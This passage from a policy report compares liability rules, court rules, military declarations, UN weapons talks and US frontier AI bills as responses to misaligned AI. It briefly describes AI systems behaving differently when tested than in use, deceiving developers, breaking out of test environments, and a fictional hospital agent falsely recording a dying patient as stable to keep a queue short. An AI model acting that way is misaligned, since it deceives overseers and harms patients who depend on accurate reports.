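The association also wants legal liability to reflect each party's role, which the EU's new Product Liability Directive does in part. The directive, which member states must apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. A patient injured by defective software can claim against its maker without proving that the maker was careless. Where technical complexity makes a defect too hard to prove, a court can presume one. This could help the family of a patient harmed by a misaligned system, because they would not have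 to establish what the system was pursuing. The EU adopted the directive in October 2024, a year before the association's statement, so the statement did not prompt the directive either. The European Commission has withdrawn a companion proposal on harm caused by fault.

The clearest case of a health profession shaping a law is AB 1979, which the California Nurses Association, a union, sponsored. The bill, one of those the California Federation of Labor Unions celebrated in September, requires licensed health professionals, not AI, to make clinical decisions. The World Health Professions Alliance had asked for much the same in May, but there is no record that it influenced the bill.

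### Courts that acted before the bar

In law, the policy instrument came before the risk category. In June 2023, the judge in *Mata v. Avianca* punished the lawyers for false citations under an existing federal rule that requires lawyers to make reasonable inquiries before signing a filing. The American Bar Association's ethics opinion came thirteen months later, so on false citations the association mostly explained what courts were already enforcing.

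Disclosure rules also began with judges. In May 2023, soon after the false citations in *Mata* reached the news, Judge Brantley Starr in Texas ordered lawyers to certify that they had not used generative AI to draft a filing, or that a person had checked its output. Other judges issued their own versions. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, proposed a similar rule for its whole region in November 2023 and, after inviting comments, dropped it in June 2024. One argument against such rules is that lawyers already answer for every citation, however they found it. A certificate reminds lawyers to check, but it adds little because the duty and the penalty already exist.

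Rules on AI evidence take longer. In August 2025 the federal judiciary published a draft Rule 707 on machine output for comment. Courts already require expert witnesses to use reliable methods and apply them reliably. The draft would hold a machine's output to the same standard when a party offers it without an expert. A federal rule must pass several committees, the Supreme Court and a waiting period in Congress, so Rule 707 could not take effect before December 2027, if it is adopted.

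The judiciary's advisory committee also considered a rule on deepfakes and kept a draft in case courts need it. Paul Grimm and Maura Grossman, who wrote about deepfakes for the bar association's AI task force, influenced the discussion by submitting proposed wording to the committee, but they did so as individuals.

The reliability standard in Rule 707 would catch a program that is often wrong. It would be less useful against one that performs well when experts test it but behaves differently when a party to a lawsuit relies on it, because the court would look at the test results.

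### Military wording in a voluntary declaration

Military instruments draw on military risk lists more directly than medical or legal instruments draw on their own professions' lists, because a defence ministry is part of the government that writes the rules. In February 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than fifty states have endorsed. Under it, states should be able to "detect and avoid unintended consequences" and to deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour. This wording comes almost unchanged from the "Governable" principle that the Pentagon adopted in 2020.

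The declaration's wording reached many governments, but it is not legally binding. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 binds the department's staff, but the department can rewrite it.

Legal review is a firmer policy instrument. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to determine whether international law would forbid a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol, but it reviews its weapons under its own policy. Reviewers need evidence of how a weapon behaves, so they draw on testing. A reviewer might approve a weapon that had hit only tanks in trials, though a misaligned weapon could have the same record.

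The review obligation covers weapons and means or methods of warfare. Lawyers disagree about whether it also covers a decision-support system that only recommends targets, so software with a large effect on who dies may get no review.

Legislators have tried to add binding rules. UPI's *Sen. Schiff introduces bill to restrict Defense Department's use of AI* describes the Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act, which Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat from California, introduced on 8 June 2026. The bill would limit autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons and AI surveillance systems. Like the military lists, it starts from the question of who has authority over a strike.

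### The Red Cross's two bans at the United Nations

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to ban two kinds of autonomous weapon. The ICRC's Laurent Gisel describes them in *World must rein in autonomous weapons* (Larson, 2026) as unpredictable weapons, whose effects operators cannot adequately anticipate, and anti-personnel weapons, which directly target people.

States have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with separate protocols for particular weapons. An expert group worked on the subject from 2024 to 2026, and its draft report of July 2026 contained possible treaty elements. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) compares the draft with what the organisation wanted.

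The draft came close to the ICRC's first ban. It would have prohibited the use of autonomous weapons whose effects in an attack nobody can anticipate and limit as the law of war requires, and it would have required testing in realistic and variable conditions. The ICRC bases this ban on existing law, which the states' own lawyers also know, so the similarity does not prove that the ICRC persuaded the states. The draft did not ban targeting people. It also left out a rule from earlier versions that limited autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. That rule would have excluded a civilian bus that an army had borrowed.

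The ICRC proposed wording to restore both. Its ban on anti-personnel weapons would cover any weapon triggered by a person's "presence, proximity or contact", a phrase from the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Besides the danger to civilians, the ICRC warns that a machine may fire on wounded or surrendering soldiers, and that police forces and criminals could later acquire weapons built for war.

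The outcome was much weaker than the draft, as *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports. The expert group adopted a heavily diluted report in September. At the treaty's review conference in November, a clear majority at first backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states supported a one-year deadline. The conference decides by consensus, so any state can block a text.

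By Thursday evening, delegates had placed the main parts of the proposal in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 a.m., "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the phrase about prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

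Magnus Løvold favours a treaty, and part of his account rests on what delegates told him in the hallways. But JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the failure to American and Russian opposition, and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the agreement leaves open whether future measures will be binding.

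The ICRC has two precedents. It helped secure a ban on blinding laser weapons under this convention in 1995. Two years later, supporters of a total ban on anti-personnel mines won a treaty by negotiating outside the convention. The United States, Russia and China have never joined that treaty, so negotiating outside the convention again would probably produce clear rules that the main military powers do not accept.

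Either ban would help against some misaligned weapons. The ban on unpredictable weapons would cover one that had learned to attack the wrong vehicles if its users could not foresee this, but they would first have to discover that it was unpredictable. The ban on targeting people does not require that discovery because it depends on what a weapon is built to detect.

### Three bills that would regulate the developers

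None of these five chains requires anyone to find out whether a system has acquired an unintended aim. American bills on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, come much closer to requiring this. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals as they stood on 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, and none has become law.

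| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | Revised bill | Introduced on 3 December | Discussion draft |
| Who evaluates models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Rules on release | No binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Government safety standards; the Commerce Secretary could block release |
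| Limits on growth in capabilities | No | No | The regulator could require them |

The July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Lori Trahan has since revised, is an attempt by legislators to write misalignment into law. Its definition of a "critical safety incident" includes loss of control of a model and a model deceiving its own developer. The deception clause follows California's SB 53 almost word for word. By the standard used for the professional lists, the definition would be graded "named", because developers do not intend their models to deceive them.

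Like SB 53, the bill exempts deception during tests designed to provoke it, so the experiment by Højmark and colleagues would not have counted as an incident. The exemption is sensible, since a company that had to report every deception it provoked in a laboratory would have a reason to stop testing for it.

The July text assigns verification to licensed organisations that must be independent of the AI industry. They would assess the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. An organisation could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be too dangerous, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This rule gives organisations a reason to report the problems they find.

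The standard they would apply is looser than it sounds, because a developer's precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Regulators weigh medicines similarly, but a patient usually receives both the benefit and the risk. With a frontier model, the benefits may go to paying customers and shareholders while the risk extends to everyone.

**Limits on growth.** The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow or on the inputs to development. CAISI could also require a given level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

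Testing examines a model after training, whereas these limits apply during development. They make sense if testers' methods may fall behind the models, a possibility that governments acknowledged at the 2026 military summit in A Coruña. They would also guard against a misaligned model that helped to train its successor and passed on its aim. The difficulty is that people disagree about how to measure the growth of a model's general abilities. Computing power is easier to count, but a developer with better methods can achieve more with the same amount.

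The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of its measures would start only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the Act's biggest weakness, given how fast AI is advancing.

Other federal bills range from observation to prohibition.

- The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have CAISI track how far AI systems research and develop their successors, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides.
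- The AI Kill Switch Act would make the largest developers maintain the ability to shut their systems down, as the Office of Rep. Lieu explains.
- A 2025 Senate bill on testing advanced AI, reproduced by congress.wiki, lists "scheming behaviors" among the things testers should report.
- Legislation from Senator Bernie Sanders would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

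Congress has been slow to act. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the bills had reached the House floor. States have moved faster. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws focused on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The White House has also acted without Congress. According to Hashim and colleagues, the MONITOR Act's licensing would in effect formalise the administration's current approach, and a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

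### Who asked for the safety bills

The sponsors of these bills hardly mention professional bodies when they say whom they listened to. The SAFE AI Act's outline came out on 19 November. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Representative Don Beyer writes that the sponsors are seeking input from "experts and safety leaders". The announcement quotes only the three sponsors. Representative Scott Peters, quoted by the Office of Rep. Obernolte, credits "researchers, experts, and civil society advocates" with improving the FRONTIER Act.

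Companies and their staff also had influence. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026), who wrote the MONITOR Act, says he has spent four years learning from experts, companies and researchers. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act responds directly to a July statement that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed. These employees watch models during training, so it is unsurprising that their proposals concern training.

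Advocacy groups have organised most visibly. On 16 September, 20 organisations and five individuals asked the Senate for mandatory safety standards and independent evaluations in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The signatories included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Future of Life Institute, but no union, medical society, bar association or relief agency. The signatory closest to one of the five communities was CommonDefense.us, a group of military veterans.

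Unions have been more active than the letter suggests. In 2024, SAG-AFTRA urged Governor Newsom to sign SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to test for catastrophic harm and be able to shut those models down. He vetoed it. The performers' union backed one of the strongest AI safety bills of its time even though its contracts did not list misalignment as a risk. A union's list of risks is therefore an imperfect guide to what it will lobby for.

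The American Federation of Teachers (AFT) is the main current example. Its president, Randi Weingarten, appeared on a panel at a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington on 15 September, as AFT notes beside her column on AI safety. On 1 December she called for independently verified safeguards, which resemble the independent verification in the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts, and a ban on recursive self-improvement, which resembles the SAFE AI Act's power over automated research. The July text of the FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI outline both came out before her statement, so if there was any borrowing, she more likely borrowed from the bills.

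The AFT's recorded endorsements of federal legislation follow its older concerns. In *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (Office of Sen. Mark Kelly, 2026), Weingarten and the Teamsters' president, Sean O'Brien, support a bill that would tax large technology companies to fund training and help for displaced workers. Weingarten's endorsement mentions safety, but the bill deals with jobs.

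Unions may also have opposed a safety measure because it was paired with a freeze on state laws. The Great American AI Act, released on 4 June, would have required twice-yearly audits of four leading developers and frozen state laws on AI development for three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) mentions labor unions in its account of the "revolt" that followed. The article gives little detail about their reasons, but unions win most of their protections in state legislatures, so they have an obvious motive to resist a freeze. The three December bills avoid that conflict by leaving stronger state laws in place.

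These records are incomplete, because press releases name the supporters whom sponsors want to highlight, and a medical or bar association may have written to a committee without publicity. The records do show that professional bodies were not among the sponsors' preferred witnesses on misalignment, whereas California's unions were central to the workplace laws.

### Concrete risks and speculative ones

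A split between two kinds of risk helps to explain why professional bodies and safety advocates work on different bills. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), the background paper for a May 2025 hearing on both kinds, separates them clearly. The paper informed legislators and has no legal force.

The committee separates automated decision systems, fairly simple tools that score or classify people to help decide who gets a job, a loan or medical care, from frontier models. It calls the risks of automated decision systems "concrete, common", and those of frontier models "speculative and remote" for the moment, but possibly catastrophic.

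The evidence for the concrete risks is substantial. The committee describes a program that Toronto used to predict when bacteria made its beaches unsafe. Officials never overrode the program, and the beaches stayed open on its advice on 64% of the days when the water was unsafe. For such systems, the committee considers notice, a right to opt out, correction of data, appeals and independent audits, all of which were in AB 1018, a bill then before the legislature. Unions and medical associations ask for several of the same measures.

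For speculative risks, the committee borrows the "evidence dilemma" from the first International AI Safety Report. Legislators who act early may adopt useless measures, but if they wait for proof they may act too late. That is a fair account of the choice, but the word "speculative" is out of date. The committee already noted that researchers had found models behaving deceptively. By November 2026, Representative Sara Jacobs was justifying the SAFE AI Act on the grounds that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems".

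Sorting by type of technology also puts misalignment only on the speculative side, and one of the committee's examples shows why this is wrong. A hospital trained a model on 15,000 pneumonia patients to find those at greatest risk, and it recommended sending people with asthma home. Patients with asthma did die less often, because doctors automatically gave them intensive care. The committee treats this as a spurious correlation. But the developers had trained the model to predict who would die when they wanted to know who needed care. Using an approximate goal like this is one of the two routes to misalignment that Bengio and colleagues describe. Under Shah and colleagues' test, the model made a mistake, because it lacked the information to do better. If a more capable system with the same goal and more information made the same recommendation, it might not count as a mistake.

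### What falls between the instruments

In the fictional field hospital described earlier, an agent recorded a dying patient as stable because it had learned to keep the queue short. The usual remedies for automated decisions, an appeal or a right to notice, would have come too late for him. The frontier bills would probably not cover the case either. In the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a catastrophic risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The clause on deception covers a model that deceives its developer, but this agent deceived nurses.

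That text's duties also apply only to frontier models, which it defines as those trained with more than 10^26 operations. They would not apply if a supplier built the hospital's agent from a smaller model. The text lets an official raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it, so a regulator could exempt models as computing became cheaper but could not extend the rules if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing.

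The SAFE AI Act's liability rule would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which would close much of the gap that the Law Commission of England and Wales identified. If the agent's model were large enough to come under the Act, the patient's family could sue its developer even though no person had intended the false entry. The rule would also give developers a financial reason to look for unintended aims before release. The final wording would determine whether a patient counts as a third party and how a court would decide that an action was unintended.

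Military exemptions leave the largest gap because they apply where mistakes can kill the most people. The EU AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The definition of catastrophic risk in the FRONTIER Act's July text excludes risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government". Governments have some reason for these exemptions, since a civilian regulator may lack the clearance to inspect a weapon and armed forces have their own reviews.

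But those reviews are the patchwork of national procedures and voluntary declarations described above, and the UN talks have added nothing binding. A supplier could try to fill the gap by contract, as Anthropic did when it sought limits on military use of its models, but the Pentagon refused those limits.

The exemptions are narrower than they look. The field hospital serves a relief agency as well as an army, so its software would not be exclusively military under the EU's rule. Under the American text, a developer would still have duties for a model it had sold to the armed forces, because those duties apply to the developer. If an agent escaped its operators' control during a lawful mission and caused harm, the July text does not specify whether the harm would be attributed to the government's lawful activity or to the model's departure from it.
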